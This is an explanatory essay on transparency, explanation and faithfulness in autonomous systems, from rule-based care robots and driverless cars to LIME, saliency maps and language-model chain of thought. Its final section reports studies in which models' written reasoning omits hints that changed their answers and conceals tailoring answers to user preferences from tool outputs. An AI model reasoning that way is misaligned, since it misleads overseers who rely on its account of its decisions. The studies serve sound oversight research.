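# Why transparency of autonomous AI decision-making matters for user trust, software debugging and certification

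## What does an autonomous system decide, and why can its decisions be hard to understand?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions itself in response to inputs, with varying degrees of human involvement. Examples include robots, drones and driverless cars, as well as software such as chatbots and programs that recommend whether a bank should grant a loan. Engineers, ethicists and regulators have argued for years that people must be able to find out how such systems reach their decisions. This demand is usually called transparency, which means that a person who needs true information about what caused a decision can get it in a usable form. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 73 of which included transparency, more than any other principle.

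Their paper describes a draft standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers, and the definition of an autonomous system given above follows that draft. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, so it covers both a robot that follows a few dozen handwritten rules and a car that has learned to drive from millions of examples.

### A care robot, a driverless car and a software agent

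*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre keep to a diet and a training programme. The robot receives heart rate, activity and glucose readings from the patient's smartwatch and counts exercise repetitions through its camera. When a patient stops exercising, the robot has to decide whether to show the next exercise, offer encouragement, ask how the patient feels, or suspend the session and call a nurse.

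A driverless car makes its decisions much faster. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and by August 2026 they had covered more than 200 million miles. Each car takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It then decides on a trajectory, the path it will follow next.

The software agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Ordinary software connected to the model lets it open files, run commands or search the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a programmer who tells the company's coding agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so nobody sets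 the sequence in advance, and a long task can take dozens of steps.

### One decision, from sensor to action

A household robot at the University of Hertfordshire shows how an input becomes an action. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues studied the Care-O-bot, a commercially available robot that worked in an ordinary suburban house with sensors on the fridge, sofa and doorbell. Its developers kept its 31 default behaviours in a database. Each behaviour pairs conditions with a list of actions that the robot performs when they hold.

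Suppose somebody leaves the fridge open. After the sensor has registered the open door for more than 30 seconds, the software checks a flag, a true-or-false value in the robot's internal state that records whether the robot has already told the user. If the flag is false, the conditions for the fridge alert are met. However, the robot can perform only one behaviour at a time, so each behaviour has a fixed priority between 0 and 90. Answering the doorbell (70) comes before the fridge alert (60), which comes before going to the kitchen (40).

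If nothing more urgent applies, the robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and announces that the fridge door is open. It then offers the user options on its screen and sets the flag to true so it does not start the same alert again.

Somebody who wants to know why the robot did or did not come into the living room can get a complete answer from the database. The combined effect of the rules is less obvious than any single rule, though. Dixon and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand into a mathematical model with 130,593 reachable states, then used a program that checks every possible path through it. They found that when the fridge is open and the user has not yet been alerted, an announcement does not always follow, because a behaviour of higher priority can run instead. An engineer can still trace each such surprise to a line that a person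 wrote and can change.

### Rules that people write and weights that nobody writes

The rehabilitation robot also has a controller made partly of rules, which are even easier to read. Under one rule, if the patient is not exercising during training, the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise. This rule has three exceptions. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot offers encouragement. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient through its screen what they would like to do. If the patient has physical problems caused by the exercise, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one listed.

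A nurse with no training in software could read this rule and disagree with it. The robot checks for physical problems only after it has tried encouragement. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that they chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and that another part of the robot's software handles severe problems. People can debate that choice before the robot is used with patients.

A learned neural network offers no such text to argue about. It consists of many simple units, each of which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output of one unit is

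y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is one further adjustable number and f is the fixed function. The outputs of some units are the inputs of others, and a large network has billions of weights. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, what data to train on and how to measure error. The training procedure then sets the weights: it runs the network on an example, compares the output with the wanted one, shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. The finished network may stop reliably for pedestrians, yet there is no line in it about pedestrians. The behaviour is spread over many weights, and a single weight may play a part in many behaviours.

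The history of self-driving software shows the change from one method to the other. In early systems, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a programmer decided how the software should represent another vehicle: its type, say, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. In a method that Waymo researchers published in 2024, the network computes a list of numbers for each object, and training determines what the numbers stand for. Some probably separate fire trucks from tree trunks. Others may reflect the position of a pedestrian's arms and legs, but nobody assigned them that job. (Waymo gave few details of what its commercial cars use; the article's author suspects that it is something similar.)

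Developers have knowingly accepted this loss of readability. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company used to prefer explicit, separate components because they were "so much easier to debug", and gave them up because writing human values into code was so difficult. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, likewise doubts that anyone could list all the variables a good driver needs.

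Language models are a more extreme case. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Its researchers traced how one model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out the last digit, which combine to give 95. No programmer designed this method, and the researchers needed special tools to recover it. Even with those tools, a person needed a few hours to understand what happens on a prompt of only tens of words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation.

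Many working systems, including the coding agent, combine parts that people can read with parts that they cannot. The agent's working state is the context window, the text available to the model, which includes the conversation so far, the contents of files and the output of commands. The software saves each message and each use of a tool to a plain text file, so a programmer can look up which error message came just before a bad edit. That record does not show how the network got from the message to the edit. When the context window fills up in a long session, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost. The agent may then make a strange decision because an instruction is missing from its context window.

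Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another mixture. One network fuses the car's sensor data and produces both a list of objects and a set of learned numerical codes. A second network, which handles images and language, adds signals about rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for instance, it can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane is clear. A third component uses these outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate validation layer then checks. Engineers can inspect the list of objects to see whether a pedestrian is missing, but they cannot read the learned codes in the same way.

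Waymo defends this design in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), arguing that it is hard to understand how a single network that turns raw images directly into steering commands reaches its decisions. This is partly a sales argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the same point as a criticism of competitors, and Understanding AI suspects that the rival designs differ less than either side admits. The validation layer also relies on AI, although the limits it enforces come from physics and traffic law. Still, the engineering argument seems sound, because readable intermediate results give people more places to check how a decision came about.

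### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who need to know the reasons for its decisions cannot find them out. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the people affected, and the characteristics of machine learning at the scale needed to make it useful. Burrell was writing about spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, but the distinction applies just as well to robots and agents.

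Even a very simple system can be kept secret. A lender could score its customers with five rules and refuse to show them to anybody. Public information about current AI agents has large gaps. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found none for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. These figures measure what companies disclose, which may be much less than what they know. The remedy is disclosure, which a law or contract can require. Winfield and colleagues note that transparency can conflict with security and privacy, and in such cases a developer might open its records only to an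 inspector who is bound to keep them confidential.

Disclosure does little for a person who cannot understand what the developer has disclosed. The Care-O-bot's rules were in a public online repository, but to understand them a resident of the house would have had to make sense of database queries and numbered flags. Teaching can help, as can an expert who acts on the person's behalf or an explanation, meaning an answer in terms that suit whoever is asking. Developers can also make the rules more readable, as De Sanctis and colleagues did by adopting a notation close to ordinary English.

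Full access and expertise are not enough to make large learned models understandable. Anthropic has every weight of its own models and employs specialists to study them, yet in 2025 it still described them as inscrutable. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect all of its parts but not understand how the parts behave together. One remedy is to research tools that trace what a network computes. Another is to design systems that produce readable intermediate results, as Waymo's car does, or to use a simpler model where it works well enough. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich warned in a 2016 talk, *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, that some of what an AI system has learned may have no short description. If so, better tools would sometimes produce accurate explanations that are too long for anyone to use.

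A system can be opaque in all of these ways at once. A passenger who wonders why a driverless car braked does not have the company's data and probably could not interpret it, and even the company's engineers might be able to explain the braking only in part. A legal right to the data would remove only the first of these obstacles.

### The arguments from trust, debugging and certification

The user-trust argument for transparency assumes that people should rely on an autonomous system where it is reliable and be wary of it elsewhere. To tell these situations apart, they must be able to predict what the system will do. Winfield and colleagues argue that this requires a simple way for them to understand what the system is doing and why.

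When an autonomous system fails, developers have to find the cause, correct it and, as Dietterich adds, avoid introducing new failures. They cannot do this reliably without information about how the system reached the faulty decision, so they need transparency too.

Transparency matters for certification, in which an authorised body formally confirms that a system meets a stated standard. The body should approve a system only on evidence that it is safe, and Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, require that a third party be able to understand and verify every safety argument. If those arguments depend on how the system makes its decisions, certifiers need access to that process.

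## What is the difference between transparency and explanation?

Transparency gives people access to information about a decision, while an explanation answers one person's question about it. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other.

### A delivery robot stops at a kerb

A small delivery robot carrying a parcel along a pavement stops at a kerb where it has to cross the road. A woman walking behind nearly trips over it and wants to know why it stopped.

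Suppose the robot's programmers used the belief-desire-intention model, a common design for software agents. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes such a robot as having beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. A belief here is a stored statement that the program treats as true. The robot can choose a plan only when its beliefs satisfy the plan's condition.

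The robot also keeps a trace, a time-ordered record of its inputs, internal states and actions. Without the routine entries, the trace of the stop looks like this:

| Step | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal added | Deliver the parcel to 14 Mill Lane |
| 2 | Belief added | The robot is at the kerb |
| 3 | Goal added | Reach the far pavement |
| 4 | Belief added | A cyclist is on the crossing |
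| 5 | Plan rejected | "Cross now": its condition (nobody is on the crossing) is false |
| 6 | Plan rejected | "Use the next crossing": its condition (the robot has waited two minutes) is false |
| 7 | Condition true | "Wait": somebody is on the crossing |
| 8 | Plan chosen | "Wait" |
| 9 | Action | Stop |

The robot's loudspeaker then plays the sentence "I stopped because a cyclist was crossing".

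A technician could use the trace to check whether the robot detected the cyclist and applied the right conditions. The woman probably only wants to know whether the robot is broken, and the sentence is enough for that. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that showing somebody a chain of causes is not the same as explaining. If the robot displayed all nine lines on a screen, the woman might work out an explanation for herself, but the robot would not have given her one.

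Miller also separates explanation from justification. "Stopping was the safest thing to do" may be a good defence of the robot's decision, but it doesn't explain how the robot reached it.

### Competing definitions of transparency

Suppose the company stores the trace on a server that only its technicians can open. Whether the robot is transparent then depends on whose definition one uses.

In their paper on the draft standard P7001, Winfield and colleagues define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, a person with an interest in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and meaningful to that stakeholder in its form and level of detail. The robot is therefore transparent to the technician but not to the woman. In P7001, explainability is the part of transparency that concerns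 non-experts, and it measures how far they can access a system's internal state and decision-making. If the robot also gives the woman an honest answer she can follow, it is explainable as well.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency as requiring that people without a technical background be able to access and understand the system's inner workings, which is close to what P7001 calls explainability. By that definition, the technicians' trace does not make the robot transparent.

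The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes nearly the opposite view. According to *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020), she holds that transparency requires only disclosing certain kinds of information, whether or not the audience can follow it. The company could meet this requirement by putting the trace online in its internal code. Ordish and colleagues accept this narrow meaning and treat communication as a separate task, because organisations often release masses of information with little regard for its intended readers. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) gives a similar disclosure-based account of language models, in which transparency means that developers disclose the model's parameters and users can observe its other workings, such as filters, calls to tools and the scores it gives to possible next words.

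Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, define a robot as transparent if its user can request accurate interpretations of its capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, as well as reports of unexpected events. They considered earlier definitions too narrow. One required only that a robot not hide that it is a machine. Others required it to report how reliable it is, or to warn the user when it detects that its own behaviour is abnormal. A robot that met these earlier definitions would not help the woman at the kerb, because she can already see that it is a machine, its average error rate does not explain this particular stop, and stopping for a cyclist is not abnormal.

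Winfield and colleagues cite this definition, but their version has "meaningful explanations" where the original has "accurate interpretations". The difference matters, because an interpretation can be accurate even if only an engineer can follow it, and an explanation can be meaningful to its audience and still be wrong. (Both papers guard against this elsewhere. Theodorou and colleagues ask for a format that people can understand, and P7001 requires honesty.)

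In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) extend the term beyond the machine and argue that research on explainable AI concentrates too much on the model. What people can find out also depends on trade secrets, on how well users understand data and algorithms, and on markets in personal data that obscure where the data came from. The robot's owner, for example, could refuse to release the trace because it is a trade secret. A city authority that saw only individual complaints might miss that the robots mostly block pavements in one district. Larsson and Heintz also warn that too much openness can invite abuse. Teenagers who knew the robot's rules, for instance, could delay its deliveries by standing on the crossing.

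These obstacles are real, but it seems better to treat them as limits on access to information than as part of what transparency means. P7001 was meant to make transparency testable, and nobody could test a robot for a property that included trade secrecy law and the public's education.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, also consider more than the machine, but they keep a precise criterion. They call a system transparent to a person in a particular role to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that person has a legitimate reason to ask. They deliberately leave aside whether the person would understand the answer. They argue that even the clearest wording will not help if the system does not contain the necessary information.

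The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and what happened in one particular run. In the incident at the kerb, even if the company published all of the robot's plans and code, the woman's lawyer would still need the trace of that run to find out whether there had been a cyclist.

The terminology remains unsettled. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) has a footnote, added after publication, correcting its account of how the computer scientist Zachary Lipton arranged the terms. Lipton used interpretability as the broad term covering both transparency and post-hoc explanation (explaining a decision afterward with a separate method). The international standards body ISO (2025) has published a taxonomy of the information that different people may need about an AI system, and covers explainability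 and interpretability in a separate document.

The P7001 definition of transparency best suits the arguments from trust, debugging and certification. For these purposes, a definition should require more than disclosure, because a file that nobody can read helps neither users nor developers. But it need not require that laypeople can understand the information, because certifiers can work from documents that only experts understand.

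### How a robot can derive a reason from its trace

Several researchers have called for robots to have a "Why did you do that?" button. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. The software records changes in these rather than saving the agent's entire state at every step, which would slow the program down. To answer a question, it works backwards through the trace. Each type of event has a rule that connects it to the earlier events that led to it. In simplified form, the two most important rules are:

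why(action) = the robot chose a plan that contains the action, because why(choice of plan)

why(choice of plan) = the plan's condition was true, and the goal or belief that triggers the plan was present

To explain the stop at the kerb (step 9), the software would search back for the most recent choice of a plan that includes stopping, which is step 8. The reasons for that choice are the condition at step 7 and the goal at step 3. A real trace would have unrelated entries between these steps, such as the robot reporting its position to the depot. The software therefore gives each course of action (an "intention") an identity number and follows only events with the matching number.

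This process could continue back to the start of the program. Koeman and colleagues decided that ordinary users would not want that, so the answer ends with the reason for choosing the plan unless the user clicks on part of the answer to learn more. If the woman asked why the robot believed there was a cyclist, the answer would be that it had perceived one.

Finally, the software translates the result into English. The robot might store its belief as *on(crossing, cyclist)*, and a dictionary that the programmer supplies would turn this into "a cyclist was crossing". The full answer would be roughly: "I stopped because I chose a plan that includes stopping. I chose it because a cyclist was crossing and I had the goal of reaching the far pavement."

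Koeman and colleagues tried the method on tutorial programs and on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The agent's developers thought the explanations would be useful to its intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs. The method had not been formally evaluated, and those users had not yet tried it.

The prototype also does not handle questions about what a robot did *not* do, which are left for later work. It logs a plan's condition only when the condition is true, so steps 5 and 6 would be missing from its trace.

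### Why this rather than that?

The robot's short sentence leaves out the plan and the goal, although both were causes of the stop. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and found that people routinely select causes in this way. They rarely expect a complete list, and what they want to hear depends on what they had expected to happen.

Miller describes why-questions as contrastive, meaning that the person asking wants to know why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), even if they do not mention the foil. Somebody who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may be wondering why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door instead. "Because she was hot" explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being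 hot is a reason to do either.

"A cyclist was crossing" has the same limitation. It explains why the robot stopped rather than crossing the road. But suppose the woman knows that these robots sometimes go on to the next crossing, and wonders why this one blocked the pavement instead. The cyclist could be a reason for doing either. She needs the answer at step 6, which is that the robot had not yet waited for two minutes. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes the general point that the causes that explain a fact relative to one foil will usually not explain it relative to another.

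Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles and other arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, the explainer only has to mention that the animal has eight legs rather than six. The explainer does not have to mention the animal's eyes or wings, or even know all the causes of the label. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that many AI systems lose this advantage by giving one full explanation of the fact and another of the foil, when the person asked only about the difference.

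*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) turns the idea into an algorithm for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. The algorithm starts from the full explanation and removes whatever does not help to explain why the foil did not happen, including any goals that the fact and the foil share. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

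Winikoff also ran the algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing, because it leaves out what both options share. At the kerb, it leaves out the goal of reaching the far pavement, since the robot would also have had that goal if it had crossed immediately.

The system may assume the wrong foil. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was meant for people wondering why the robot had not tossed the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because tossing had never occurred to them. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

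Some philosophers deny that every why-question has an implied foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people sometimes ask about a plain fact because they want to know how it fits into the world. Answering such a question requires an unbroken chain of causes. An engineer who reviews the stop at the kerb may want that chain, and would learn more from the trace than from any short answer.

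### The same stop with a neural network

Now suppose the company replaces the plans with a neural network that takes in camera images and produces a speed and a steering angle ten times a second. At the kerb, the speed drops to zero. The company has saved the images, all the weights, and the output of every unit in the network. Anyone with these records can repeat the calculation and get zero again.

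This record is more complete than the nine-line trace, but Koeman and colleagues' method cannot find a reason in it. The speed was zero because of a weighted sum in the network's last layer, which depended on hundreds of numbers in the layer before, and so on back to millions of pixels. Every step is a true cause, but the chain contains no plan or condition at which the software could sensibly stop tracing, and no dictionary could translate the numbers, because no programmer gave them a meaning. The earlier robot could mention a cyclist because somebody had written a rule about people on the crossing.

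Engineers could still experiment by erasing the cyclist from the image and running the network again. If the robot now drives on, the cyclist made a difference, which is what many philosophers mean by a cause. But that finding comes from the new run, not from the record of the stop. If the erased area also contained the cyclist's shadow, the engineers would need further runs to find out which of the two mattered.

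The second robot is transparent if disclosure is enough, as in O'Neill's account. It doesn't seem transparent by the P7001 definition, since its record is in a form that means little to anyone. Even so, Winfield and colleagues write that deep neural networks challenge explainability "at least", though not necessarily transparency in general.

The first robot is a clearer case of transparency without explanation. If its loudspeaker breaks, a technician can still use the trace to find out exactly why the robot stopped, but the woman on the pavement gets no explanation.

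The reverse is just as easy to build. The company could fit the second robot with a separate program that looks for cyclists in the camera image. Whenever the robot stops and this program finds one, the loudspeaker plays "I stopped because a cyclist was crossing". This answer would satisfy the woman, and it might be true. But the program plays no part in the decision to stop, so the robot would give the same answer if the network had reacted to a shadow instead. Brännström and colleagues warn that explanations can satisfy people without being grounded in the actual decision process.

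Many definitions of explanation do not require an explanation to be correct. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines several earlier definitions and defines an explanation as information that contributes to somebody's understanding of something, in a certain context and for a certain goal. The system that explains may be separate from the system it explains, as when a phone app tells its user why a coffee machine did not work. This definition does not require the information to be correct, but the paper proposes adding that requirement.

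### Is a raw log enough?

Winfield and colleagues report that the people who drafted P7001 disagreed about whether a transparent system need only provide information, such as a log, or must also put it into context, for instance as an explanation. Some doubted that context was desirable, because the system would then produce its own interpretation of events, which could introduce bias or error.

In the kerb example, the first robot's stored belief was only that a cyclist was *on* the crossing. The dictionary turned this into "a cyclist was crossing", which implies movement. If the cyclist had stopped in the middle of the road, the sentence would be wrong even though the trace was right, and an investigator who had only the sentence would look for a moving bicycle.

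Even raw logs involve interpretation and selection. The entry "a cyclist is on the crossing" is an interpretation of camera data, and the software may have misclassified a person with a pushchair as a cyclist. Somebody also had to choose which events to record. A log without rejected plans could be accurate but would not show why the robot did not go to the next crossing. Readers must also interpret the log themselves, and most users could not do so.

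The draft standard largely avoids choosing by setting separate requirements for each group. At the higher levels, accident investigators get detailed logs, while users get a function that answers "why did you just do that?". Koeman and colleagues' prototype suggests a way to connect the two. Users can click through from an answer to the reasons behind it, so a doubtful investigator can trace the sentence back to the recorded events and notice that the log contains nothing about movement. The second robot's sentence leads back only to the separate program that detects cyclists, so an investigator could confirm that a cyclist was there but not that the robot stopped for one.

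## Can an explanation misreport how a decision was made?

The second delivery robot could stop because of a shadow and then mention a cyclist over its loudspeaker, because a separate program produces the explanation after the decision. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches what actually caused the decision its faithfulness. An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was bad. For example, if a lender's program turned somebody down because of a typing error in their postcode, a letter giving that error as the reason would be faithful.

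### Changing the supposed cause

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the decision changes. Engineers could test the robot's explanation this way by erasing the cyclist from the image.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3, a Google language model, had to explain an animation program. The program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the same request.

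The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model, because they suggest the limits of a range. To test this, the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. The error returned with the names "upper" and "lower", but not with "multiplier" and "offset". Karvonen and colleagues found this case with an automated system in which one language model looks for odd behaviour in another and runs 5 to 15 such experiments to find the cause, at a cost of a dollar or two per investigation.

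The test can go wrong in several ways. An edit may change two things at once, as when engineers erase the cyclist and the shadow together. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the researchers collected 30 responses to each version. A decision may also have two causes, either of which is enough. If the robot would stop for either the cyclist or the shadow, erasing only the cyclist makes no difference, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the cyclist did not matter. They would have to erase each one separately and then both.

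Even a successful test shows only which features of the input made a difference. It doesn't show how the network used them.

### Fitting a simple formula around one decision

Feature-attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs no access to a model's weights, so it works on any model that engineers can run repeatedly.

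To explain the stop at the kerb, LIME would first divide the camera image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It would then make thousands of copies of the image, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and run the network on every copy. Finally, it would fit a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the patches that are still visible. The formula g is the one that minimises

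Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the original image, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy still shows. The network's output for the copy is f(z), so the expression in brackets is the formula's error. The factor πₓ(z) makes errors count for more on copies that resemble the original:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures how much the copy differs from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that difference grows. To keep the result readable, g is a weighted sum of at most K patches, where K might be ten, and its weights are the explanation.

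LIME handles text in the same way, by deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

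The formula is only an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues are open about where it fails. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches can express the reason. A weighted sum also fits badly when causes interact. Take the robot that stops whenever it sees the cyclist or the shadow, and write 1 for stopping and 0 for driving on. The network outputs 1 if both are visible, 1 if either is visible alone, and 0 if neither is. If these four cases counted equally, the best-fitting sum would be

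g = 0.25 + 0.5 · cyclist + 0.5 · shadow

Removing only the cyclist or only the shadow would change nothing, but a reader would conclude that each contributed half of the decision and that removing one would make a stop less likely. The formula also gives 1.25 for the original image, where the network's output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring such errors and showing them to the user, who could then tell when to doubt an explanation.

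LIME's random sampling is another weakness, because two runs on the same decision may produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Heat maps and randomised networks

Other feature-attribution methods use the network's internals. Many produce a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels supposedly mattered more to the decision. The simplest version calculates how much a very slight change to each pixel would change the output.

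*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some of these maps had little to do with the network they were supposed to explain. The researchers reasoned that because a network's weights contain everything it has learned, replacing them with random numbers should completely change a faithful map. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

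In their second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than guess on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot show what the correctly trained network learned about shoes and shirts.

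The simple gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps of a small bird stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The numbers behind their maps changed a great deal, but a person could still make out the bird. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which is standard image software that uses no network or training data. Its outlines looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. People had found those maps convincing because they traced the object in the picture, which an edge detector also does.

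*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network learned to name the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the answer, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The randomisation test's result therefore depends on the images and the task. A failure on pictures of single objects is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, though the warning about judging maps by eye still holds.

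A map that passes the tests may still explain very little. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, yet they look essentially the same. The maps show where in the image the evidence was, but not how the network used it.

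### What a language model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces these steps in the same way as any other text, and they are not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer, though a reader may take them for a trace of that computation.

Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and added one of six types of hint pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

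Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of text. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. Across all 12 models it did so in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint also mattered:

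| Hint given to the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A second way of judging the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also ran each version of a question only once, though on settings that limit randomness, so a few answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, an explanation that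 left out the hint was accurate.

People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

A language model that works as an agent may pick up cues from emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 downloadable models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool the agent had supposedly called, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history.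 Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it, which is a stricter standard than a passing mention of the preference.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Instructing the models to state the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. An engineer who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it gave biased advice is therefore least likely to find the cause when it is in a retrieved document, which is also where it is hardest to spot unaided.

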